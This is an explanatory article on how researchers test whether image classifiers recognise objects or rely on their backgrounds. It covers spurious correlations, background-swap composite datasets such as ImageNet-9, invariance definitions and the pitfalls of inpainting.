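# Testing whether a vision model recognises the object or its background

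## Why an ordinary test cannot show which rule a model learned

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, in which a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, determine how the pixels turn into a label. Developers collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's labels mostly match the human ones, without anyone writing a description of a cow into the program. The finished network may score well because it recognises the animal or because it recognises the sort of place where the animal usually stands. An ordinary test can give the same result in both cases, so researchers have built a family of tests to tell them apart.

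The usual example is a cow. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image tagger that correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture, with a confidence of 0.99, but missed cows on a beach or labelled them only as "mammal". In such a picture, the pixels that show the cow are the object region, or foreground, and the rest are the background. Context is broader and covers everything in the scene that makes a cow more or less likely, including the background and other objects, such as a milking stool.

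### How training arrives at a rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes training as a loop. The network starts with random parameters and labels some training pictures. A formula called the loss function turns the mismatch between its labels and the human ones into a number, and an optimiser then changes the parameters to make that number smaller next time. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a change that makes green texture count towards "cow" lowers the loss, just as a change that makes horns count towards "cow" does. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) explains that because the objective is only to reduce error, networks use any cue that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

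The learned rule is the way of deciding that a model acquires in training. The intended rule is the one its designers wanted it to learn, which here is based on the object. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but may not hold in use. A shortcut is a learned rule that works on data like the training data but fails when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

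Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy on a random part of the labelled pictures that they set aside before training. This is called an in-distribution test because the test and training pictures come from the same source and were drawn in the same way. It is a good check against memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training pictures would do badly on new ones. But a random split also carries the link between grass and cows into the test set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. The shuffling removed the information about which patterns stay the same from one writer to the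 next.

### Two rules on three test sets

Suppose a classifier has to separate waterbirds from landbirds, as in the Waterbirds dataset, a standard collection for this kind of test. It is given 1,000 pictures, half of each kind. In 95% of them, the bird is on its usual background, which is water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. The classifier could learn either of two rules. The shape rule uses the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time on either background. The background rule answers "waterbird" if the picture contains water and "landbird" if it doesn't, so it is right exactly when the bird is on its usual background.

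| Test set of 1,000 pictures | Birds on their usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same mix as in training | 950 | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced | 500 | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed | 50 | 5% | 90% |

The rule that ignores birds scores 95% on the ordinary test, five points more than the shape rule, so a developer who keeps the model with the best score will keep the one that ignores birds. The score doesn't reveal which rule a model learned, because a better shape rule that erred on only 5% of birds would also score 95%. The 50 pictures in which the bird and background don't match could show which rule it learned, but they count for only a twentieth of the average, and they can't be examined separately unless someone has recorded the background of every picture.

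Combining the two cues does not help much here. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 140 of the 1,000 pictures, and the background rule is right on 95 of those and the shape rule on 45. A network with only these two yes-or-no cues would therefore do best on this data by always following the background.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison with real networks. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and they flipped a quarter of the labels so that no rule based on the digit could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set. The network scored 87.4% under the training conditions and 17.1% on the test. A network that saw only grey pictures scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Colour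 alone would have given about 85% and 10%, so the first network had evidently learned only a little from the digits. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which training accuracy climbed towards 99% as the match between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 98%, while accuracy with the match reversed fell to 14%. A shape-only rule stayed near 85% on both.

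The pattern in these toy problems also appears with photographs. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each category of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its own JPEG compression setting, a cue that people can hardly see. They then varied the strength of the link between category and setting by changing how often the training pictures followed the assignment. On test pictures with the same link, accuracy rose as the link grew stronger, so anyone who checked only those pictures would have thought the model kept improving. On the original test pictures, accuracy held steady for weak links and dropped for strong ones.

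### Four nested classes of rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each inside the one before. The first contains every possible rule. If the task is to tell white stars from white moons, even a useless rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel belongs to this class. The second contains the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these rules fit accidental features of those pictures and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. The third contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, including shortcuts. The fourth contains the intended rule, which still works when the conditions change.

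"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small experiment in which a simple three-layer network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer indicated the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

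At least three rules would have passed the in-distribution test: one based on shape, one based on location, and one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the obvious choice, though people see it that way. The network's design partly determines which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so it could not have learned the location rule, as Geirhos and colleagues note. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in practical systems, from medical imaging to language processing, where one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

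The three rules also show that any one changed test provides only narrow evidence. Moving the shapes exposes a location rule but not a pixel-counting rule, which the tester can detect only by varying the sizes.

Across many networks, those with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to do better on data from elsewhere, and researchers have often read this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes that reading. On wildlife pictures from a camera location absent from training, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 of these pictures, about 16%, it was −0.77, so the networks with the highest in-distribution accuracy tended to do worst. This result calls for some caution, because an algorithm had searched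 for a subset that would produce it. However, the team checked its subsets on networks not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified pictures gave a clearly negative correlation. Such subsets ranged from 6% of the pictures in a benchmark of sketches to about three quarters of a chest X-ray collection.

### Why backgrounds are easy to learn

In the bird example, the background predicts the label better than shape does, which is enough to explain why training would favour it. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that a classifier can rely on the background even when the object predicts the label perfectly. They represented handwritten digits in a form that let a simple classifier separate the two classes perfectly, then added one value to stand for a background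 colour. The more closely that value matched the label in training, the lower the accuracy fell when they reversed the match. They trace the effect to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation produces in the data, one geometric and one statistical. In easy tasks with neither skew, the classifiers they studied did not rely on the background.

The size of a feature also affects how much a network relies on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, every picture held a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. When the circle was larger, a standard network relied on its colour more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even if that colour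 was the less reliable clue. Because backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, the team also trained networks on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird was a 99% reliable clue to the label. These networks still used the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on pictures where bird and scene disagreed. Because the experiments changed these properties directly, they are fairly good evidence that size and colour are part of the reason networks rely on the background.

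Backgrounds are also often simple. A patch of blue takes less computation to detect than the outline of a duck in any pose. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of swans and bears. Colour separates white swans from nearly all bears, failing only on polar bears, while shape would separate them almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. Swapping the digits at random reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while swapping the vehicles barely changed it. These images were designed as an extreme case, and photographs rarely contain two cues so cleanly separated.

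A model trained on a larger collection of pictures can still learn to rely on the background, because cows appear on grass in large collections too. The problem also extends to large vision-language models, which learn from images together with text and can answer questions about a picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a benchmark of spurious correlations for these models.

### Changing the conditions and searching for failures

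To tell the rules apart, a tester has to break the link between object and background. An out-of-distribution test does this with images that differ systematically from the training images, such as the balanced and reversed bird sets. The tester chooses the change in advance and measures accuracy under that stated condition. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test of this kind needs a clear shift away from the training data, a well-defined intended answer (which rules out pictures of pure noise), and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. The last requirement suits a research benchmark better than a check on one particular model, where an easy pass is also informative.

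An adversarial background is one that somebody has selected or constructed because it makes the model err, which is why Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as worst-case out-of-distribution data specific to a model. Scores on adversarial backgrounds are not comparable with scores on randomly chosen ones. Suppose a model errs on 2% of randomly chosen backgrounds, and a tester tries 100 backgrounds for each bird and keeps any that causes an error. If the errors are independent, the tester will succeed with about 87% of the birds. The 2% estimates how often the model would fail if backgrounds in use were as random as those in the test, while the 87% measures how easily a determined search can find a failure.

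## What it means to rely on the background

The statement that a model relies on the background can mean four different things, listed in the table below. Each can be true while the next is false, and each needs its own measurement. Internal features are the numbers a network computes from a picture before its last layer turns them into a label.

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The background contains information about the label | Train a new classifier on pictures with the object removed and compare it with guessing |
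| The model's internal features encode that information | Freeze the model and train a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the background from its features |
| The output changes when the background changes | Put several backgrounds behind the same object and count the answers that change |
| The change causes errors | Compare accuracy on the same objects before and after the change |

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, showed that a background can contain much more information about an object than a network trained on ordinary photographs uses. They blacked out the rectangle around each object in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on what was left. It named the missing object correctly 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs scored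 only 3.8% on the same blacked-out pictures. Neither figure reflects the background alone, because the black rectangle still shows the object's size and proportions, and the ordinary network had not been trained on pictures with blacked-out rectangles.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, filled the holes with plausible scenery instead. Six current models, none specially trained on backgrounds, averaged 13.3% on these pictures. But a model may use the scenery only when the object is missing. To show that the output depends on the background, a tester has to keep the object and change what surrounds it. Bersch and colleagues did this with composite images, which place an object cut from one picture on the background of another. As the backgrounds became less related to the object, the accuracy of the 35 models they tested fell by about 9 to 19 points. All the pictures in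 that comparison were composites, so the cutting and pasting alone can't explain the fall.

### Models that fail although they have learned the object

A model that makes errors because of the background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard network on Waterbirds. It was right 73.8% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When they replaced the scenery in the test pictures with plain grey, this worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The same change raised the worst-group accuracy of another network, trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, from 38.4% to 94%.

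The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole picture was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. A large enough background score can therefore outweigh the bird's score even when the network has recognised the bird.

This suggested replacing only the network's last layer, which takes little compute. The new layer was trained on a small set of pictures in which bird and background were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy on the training mix of birds and backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the new layer gave less weight to the background, which matches the bird in 95% of that mix.

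The network had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned its bird features there, though the team found similar results on other datasets without that pretraining. In digit-and-vehicle pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, the repair, a new last layer, could not reliably recover the vehicle if the digit had matched the label in every training picture.

Bersch and colleagues found a related pattern in a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and then combines what it computes from each. In some composites, many patches indicated the right object but the final label was wrong. A procedure that used the patches again raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although the team measured this on the same pictures it had used to develop the procedure. Most of the accuracy lost on unrelated backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object,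 so poor combination explains only part of the failures.

### Background invariance

A model is background-invariant if its output for an object stays the same whatever the background. That is, *f*(*o*, *b*) = *f*(*o*, *b′*) for a model *f*, an object region *o* and any two backgrounds *b* and *b′*. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) aims for this invariance in training by pasting objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. An alternative is to cut out the object and classify it alone, but that requires a reliable way to find the object in every new picture.

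An invariant model can still be inaccurate. For example, a program that answers "cow" to every picture is perfectly invariant. Because the definition covers every possible background, testing a sample of backgrounds can refute invariance but can't prove it.

The output can mean the label or the scores behind it, and the scores may move a long way before the label changes. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured how far the scores moved in three vision-language models, which classify a picture by matching it to written descriptions. They made four composites of each bird, changing the background but not the bird's size or position. For each composite they recorded the margin, which is the score of the model's original answer minus the score of the alternative. In OpenAI's CLIP, switching the background between land and water moved the margin 1.67 times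 as much, on average, as switching to another scene of the same type. In Google's SigLIP, the ratio was 1.39.

The same-type swaps serve as a control because cutting and pasting disturbs a picture whatever the new scene shows. A model that ignored the background entirely would give the same output after these swaps too, so the ratio measures dependence on the type of place, not on the background as a whole.

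A change in the margin matters even if the label stays the same. Developers often let a model answer only when its margin is large and send the other pictures to a person. Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold so that the models would answer about 80% of pictures. In the combination of bird and background that the models answered least often, the share answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share.

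If a model's output changes when the background changes, that alone doesn't show why. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector by placing each of 44 seals in 15 new environments. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. It missed 14 of the 44 seals on a beach, but almost none in an office or a city. If it had mainly learned that seals belong on beaches, it should have missed more of them in offices and cities. The study's explanation is that sand, rocks and snow sometimes hid the seal's features. A detector affected by camouflage also depends on the background, but a developer would treat that problem differently from a learned shortcut such as expecting seals on beaches.

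### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. A tester then swaps the backgrounds, and 10 right answers become wrong while 10 wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, even though 20 answers have changed.

In general, let *r* be the number of answers that turn from right to wrong, *w* the number that turn from wrong to right, and *s* the number that change from one wrong label to another. For *n* pictures:

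- accuracy lost = (*r* − *w*) / *n*
- flip rate = (*r* + *w* + *s*) / *n*

The flip rate, which measures whether the output depends on the background, is always at least as large as the change in accuracy and can be much larger. The useful measure of harm is *r*, the number of objects that the model identified on one background but missed on another. A tester can find *r* only by pairing each object's answers across the two backgrounds.

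This kind of cancellation happens in practice, at least with text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of nonsense words in front of exam questions for language models. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by 4.3 percentage points on average. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, that chance fell by 19.7 points.

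These figures already account for random variation in the models' answers. The team asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without, then estimated how much two sets of answers to the plain questions would differ and subtracted that amount. A vision-language model that generates its answers with some randomness needs this correction, but an ordinary image classifier doesn't, because it always returns the same label for the same image.

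An average over several models can hide opposite effects in the same way. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model LLaVA named 62% of objects correctly in full scenes and 71% when the scene was masked out. The other model in the study, InternVL, did better with the scene.

### When invariance costs accuracy

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance in terms of cause and effect. Let *X* be the input, *Y* its label and *Z* something that should not influence the prediction, here the background. *X*(*z*) is the input that would have arisen if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*. Nobody can photograph the same duck at the same moment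 on a lake and in a forest, so a composite image only approximates the counterfactual one. For example, it omits how forest light would have fallen on the feathers.

Invariance cannot be checked directly without the missing pictures, but it has a consequence that ordinary data can test. If the label causes the input, as a bird's species causes its appearance, an invariant model's outputs must be independent of the background among pictures with the same label. So landbirds on water should get the same distribution of scores as landbirds on land. A model can pass this check without being invariant, because changing the background may raise the scores of some pictures and lower those of others, leaving the distribution for each group the same.

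An invariant rule can be less accurate than one that relies on a spurious correlation, because the correlation may still hold where people use the model. In the earlier bird example, the shape rule is invariant and is right 90% of the time. The background rule is more accurate only when more than 90% of the birds are on their usual background.

Veitch and colleagues also point out that a counterfactually invariant model gives up some information that remains useful when the correlation changes. Some parts of an input depend on both the label and *Z*. A duck's reflection, for example, needs water but shows the outline of the duck. The reflection would disappear on land, so a counterfactually invariant model can't use it, even if it would help to identify a half-hidden duck in any collection of photographs.

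Their theorem states when there is no such loss. It considers changes in which the causal relations and the frequency of each label stay fixed and only the non-causal link between label and background varies. Under these changes, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance if two conditions hold:

- Once the background and the parts of the picture that it doesn't affect are known, the rest of the picture adds nothing about the label.
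- No background occurs with only one label.

Without these conditions, the invariant model may discard useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues tested their methods only on text, mainly product reviews. The models they trained to be more invariant did somewhat worse on reviews similar to the training data and better when the correlation changed.

### Cases that strain the definition

A background swap is a fair test only if the right answer stays the same, as it does for a cow. The right answer may change when the label is an activity such as skiing. Someone in ski boots on a snowy slope is probably skiing, while the same person in the same pose on a shop carpet is probably trying on equipment. A model that changes its answer after this swap is behaving as its designers would want. If the label is "holding skis", the answer should stay the same.

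Some labels include the setting. ImageNet has a category for coral reefs, but a reef is itself a setting, so a tester has no separate object to move to another background. Labels such as "fishing boat at sea" name both an object and a place, so a test of the boat has to keep the sea or shorten the label to "fishing boat".

An object's shadow counts as background because it lies outside the object region. If the tester swaps the background without copying the shadow, the swap removes evidence about the object, but copying the shadow also copies some of the original ground. Either choice is defensible, but their results are not directly comparable.

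When an object is tiny or blurred, its region of the image may not contain enough information to determine the label. A grey speck is probably a computer mouse if it is beside a keyboard and a live mouse if it is on a barn floor. A model that is strictly invariant to the background has to give the same answer in both places, so it will be wrong in one of them unless it declines to answer.

### The argument over legitimate context

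People also use the background to recognise objects. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers a photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. When volunteers could see only the object, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole picture made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. The surroundings still helped when they were moderately blurred. When the team pasted objects into scenes where they did not belong, volunteers were less accurate than when they saw the object alone.

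Backgrounds also both help and harm vision-language models. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked six of these models to name an object in a marked region. When visual noise partly hid the object, accuracy fell from about 80% to 50% for the original objects, and from between 40% and 50% to almost zero for objects the team had inserted in their place. When the object was clear and the scene was hidden, the models got better at naming objects that did not fit the scene.

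These results support a weaker standard than invariance, in which a model may rely more on the background when the object is unclear. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built on this principle, which makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together. The network also estimates its confidence *p*, between 0 and 1, in the object-only prediction. The final answer gives weight *p* to the object-only prediction and 1 − *p* to the combined one, so the network can still classify a clearly visible pig in the sky as a pig.

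But people's use of context doesn't justify every use a network makes of it. Zhu and colleagues compared volunteers with AlexNet on pictures sorted into 127 broad categories, training separate networks for object-only and background-only pictures. With only the object visible, people were right 81.3% of the time and the network 75.3%. With only the background visible, people were right 18.4% of the time and the network 41.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the background network was trained on about 289,000 such pictures. Still, it shows that a trained network can extract far more from backgrounds than people normally do, including regularities that may be specific to one collection of photographs.

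The reply to the argument from human vision is that a model's intended use decides which cues are acceptable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The most common reason, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation might not hold in new data. Other reasons were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was not one a person would use (18%). Only 4% relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang point to an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, in which an angler holds up the catch. The angler is irrelevant if the task is to name the fish, but essential if it is to describe the picture.

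They also complain that researchers rarely say which new data a model should generalise to, even though no correlation holds under all conditions. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to the analyst to decide whether a dependence is spurious in a given application. The choice of test therefore depends partly on how the model will be used. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, grass may be acceptable evidence for a cow, since most of the cows will be on grass and a mistake does little harm. Relying on grass would be dangerous in a system that warns drivers about animals on the road.

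*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, uses a different criterion. It accepts that context can be useful and treats a background cue as harmful when the cue alone is enough to produce a label for an absent object. Labelling an empty pasture "cow" would count as harmful reliance under this criterion, but missing a cow on a beach would not, even though a miss is the worse error when the model is used to find stray cattle.

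## Test images made by swapping backgrounds

Most background-swap tests use composite images, such as those in Waterbirds and ImageNet-9. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 for *Noise or Signal*, a study of how ImageNet classifiers use backgrounds. The dataset has nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. The team merged ImageNet's narrower categories into these classes because too few photographs in each category had a bounding box, a rectangle people drew around the object.

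### Building a composite

The procedure has six steps, and later collections mostly repeat it with better tools.

1. Find the object. Xiao and colleagues used the bounding boxes and kept only photographs with exactly one. They dropped a photograph if the crop that a classifier normally makes would remove half the box or more.
2. Cut it out. A rectangle contains scenery as well as the object, so they ran GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates the object's outline, and dropped any photograph on which it failed.
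3. Fill the hole. They took the largest rectangular strip of scenery outside the box, repeated it across the picture like wallpaper, and used this pattern to cover the box.
4. Choose a new background. It can come from a photograph of the same class, of a randomly chosen class, or of the next class on a fixed list.
5. Paste the object into the new scene and keep its label.
6. Check the results. The team went through the test pictures by hand. They removed cut-outs that had kept much of the old scene or missed the object, and background pictures that still showed one, such as a second dog outside the box.

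These steps produced seven altered versions of the original pictures.

| Version | Object region | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle of repeated scenery | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class |
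| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class |

Backgrounds in Mixed-Rand carry no information about the label, while Mixed-Next places all objects of a given class on backgrounds from the same wrong class. Networks trained on the background-only versions were right on roughly 40% to 50% of the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing, so the original backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label.

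### The background gap

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after training on the whole of ImageNet, it is

82.3% − 76.3% = 6.0 percentage points.

The same design scored 89.9% and 75.6% after training only on ImageNet photographs of the nine classes, a gap of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6.0 to 13.6 points in five networks trained on ImageNet and 12.6 to 22.0 points in five trained only on the nine classes.

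These figures slightly understate the effect of a wrong background, because the randomly chosen class is sometimes the object's own. If that happens one time in nine, the nine-class ResNet-50 loses about 16 points when the background comes from another class. The gap is also an average over many backgrounds. Those that the team selected because they caused errors misled a network on 87.5% of the objects. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) notes that *Mixed-Rand* averages can also hide a harmful combination of class and background, because the background paired with a class varies from picture to picture.

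It is unclear why training on ImageNet gives a smaller gap. The reason may be that a network has to use the object to tell many narrow categories apart, since the scenery behind two breeds of dog is much the same. But when Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 narrow categories instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Enlarging the training set barely changed the gap.

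Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had smaller gaps, though two networks more accurate than ResNet-50 had gaps of 7.8 and 8.7 points. The more accurate networks also tended to do better on background-only pictures, even though backgrounds misled them less often.

### Why both pictures have to be composites

The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs. Comparing its accuracy on the originals with its accuracy on Mixed-Rand would give a loss of 19.9 points, more than three times the background gap. But the model also lost 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background suits the class.

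Pasting probably causes much of that earlier loss. Cutting out the object leaves rough edges and may bring along traces of the old scene. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same cut-outs, so these faults lower both scores and largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. They may not cancel completely, because a fringe of grass around a dog is less conspicuous on another lawn than on a road. Some of the 13.9 points may not come from editing faults at all, since Mixed-Same also removes the object from its original scene, where the light and scale matched.

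The background-only pictures have a different fault. The patch that covers a removed object shows how big the object was, and classes differ in typical object size. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect with networks trained on pictures whose backgrounds gave no useful information about the class. A network trained only on objects against black should have scored at chance on background-only pictures, but it scored about 23%. One trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%, possibly because object size is harder to learn from those composites.

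An object's silhouette gives the model even more information than a black rectangle does. The nine-class ResNet-50 was right on 55.8% of the No-FG pictures, which keep the object's outline, but on only 34.0% of the pictures with a black rectangle. A good score on pictures with no visible object is therefore weak evidence that the model got the answer from the background, unless the tester has also hidden the object's shape and size.

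### The pictures that needed their backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also looked for photographs that a network could not label without the background. For each one, they compared the network's answers on the full photograph, the Mixed-Rand composite (as a stand-in for the object alone) and the background alone. They counted the background as necessary if the network was right on the full photograph and wrong on the composite, whether or not the background alone was enough. This was true of about 35% of the test pictures. In about 3%, the original background misled the network even though it could recognise the object.

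The 35% probably overestimates how often the object alone was not enough. A network can fail on a Mixed-Rand composite because the new scene misleads it or because the cut-out is poor. The network behind this figure scored 86.0% on original photographs, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. So it had already lost about 12 of the 32 points on Mixed-Same, where the new backgrounds come from the same class as the object.

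The test on black backgrounds helps to divide the remaining 20 points between the help from a suitable scene and the harm from a random one. The network scored 63.2%, about halfway between its scores on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the two effects seem to be about equal. However, plain black is also unfamiliar and may have lowered the score.

### Training on random backgrounds

A natural remedy is to train on pictures whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on all the others. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

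| Training pictures | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

Training on Mixed-Rand reduced the gap from 20.2 points to about zero, but it also lowered accuracy on original photographs by 12.7 points. Most of that loss appears to have come from training on composites at all, because a network trained on Mixed-Same (second row), which could still use the background, lost 10.9 points on the same photographs. Breaking the link between class and background accounts for only about 2 points.

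The last row shows that a network can rely on the background without having a large positive background gap. This network trained on Mixed-Next and learned to associate each type of scene with the class before it on the list. Its background gap was −4.8 points, yet its accuracy fell by almost 30 points between Mixed-Next and Mixed-Same.

### Filling the hole with a generative model

Repeated strips of scenery don't look like a real place. Inpainting networks, which learn from many photographs how to complete a picture, can produce a much more natural fill. Xiao and colleagues avoided them because such a network may fill a hole with whatever usually belongs there. If insects often sit on flowers in its training pictures, it may fill a hole in a flower by adding an insect. The background would then contain an object of the class that the tester had removed. Inpainting methods were also slow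 and inaccurate on large holes at the time, and objects in ImageNet are often large.

Later work describes the same problem. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports that two inpainting tools used to draw new scenes around objects blurred the boundary between object and background and added extra objects associated with the foreground. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) warns that diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can insert content that looks plausible but is wrong.

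Many researchers now use learned inpainting anyway, but check the results. In *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025), a segmentation model proposes up to three outlines for each object, and an inpainting model fills the hole that each would leave. Six classifiers then score the results. The best outline is one where the classifiers recognise the cut-out on grey but do not find its class in the filled background. The score also penalises overly large cut-outs. The team discarded roughly a tenth of the backgrounds because the fill covered 80% or more of the picture, and slightly blurred the edges of each cut-out before pasting.

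In their training experiments, accuracy rose by 25.7 points when they replaced ordinary photographs, which still contained their own objects, with filled backgrounds. Blurring the edges added 0.1 points. Leftover objects were evidently a far bigger problem than rough edges during training, though their relative importance may differ when testing a trained network.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) used further safeguards when removing dogs from scenes to make its test pictures. It widened each dog's outline by five pixels so that no rim of fur remained, and prompted the inpainting model for an empty scene without dogs or other animals. It generated three fills for each scene and screened them for leftover animals before choosing one.

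As a control, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ran its image editor without requesting any edit and marked every region where the output differed from the input. A tester can feed these outputs to the vision model and subtract any resulting change in its answers from the apparent effect of a background swap.

### Cut-outs that people have rated

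Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, get better outlines by taking their objects from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with the object marked pixel by pixel. They pasted these objects onto real backgrounds from collections of scenes and textures, and onto abstract ones such as plain white, plain black and random noise. *ImageNet-BG* has 434,121 pictures, including the unaltered ones.

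It also adds a human rating of how well each class suits being moved to a new background. An annotator scored every class for detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness, and gave it an overall grade. The results differ greatly by grade. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from unaltered photographs to real backgrounds for four of the 13 classifiers that Piekarek and Szyc tested.

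| Classifier | All classes | Top-rated classes only |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −25.4 | −22.4 |
| ResNet-152 | −14.2 | −9.3 |
| ViT-L | −18.0 | −12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | −9.5 | −4.9 |

ConvNeXt-L, a recent convolutional network, was the most robust of the 13 models, and its measured loss roughly halves when only the top-rated classes are counted. Poor cut-outs probably explain part of the difference, but the low-rated classes also include many objects that people rarely see alone. On real backgrounds, average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.4% for neck braces and from 98.4% to 10.2% for maypoles. A neck brace without a neck is hard to recognise on any background, so these drops are weak evidence of how much the models rely on scenery.

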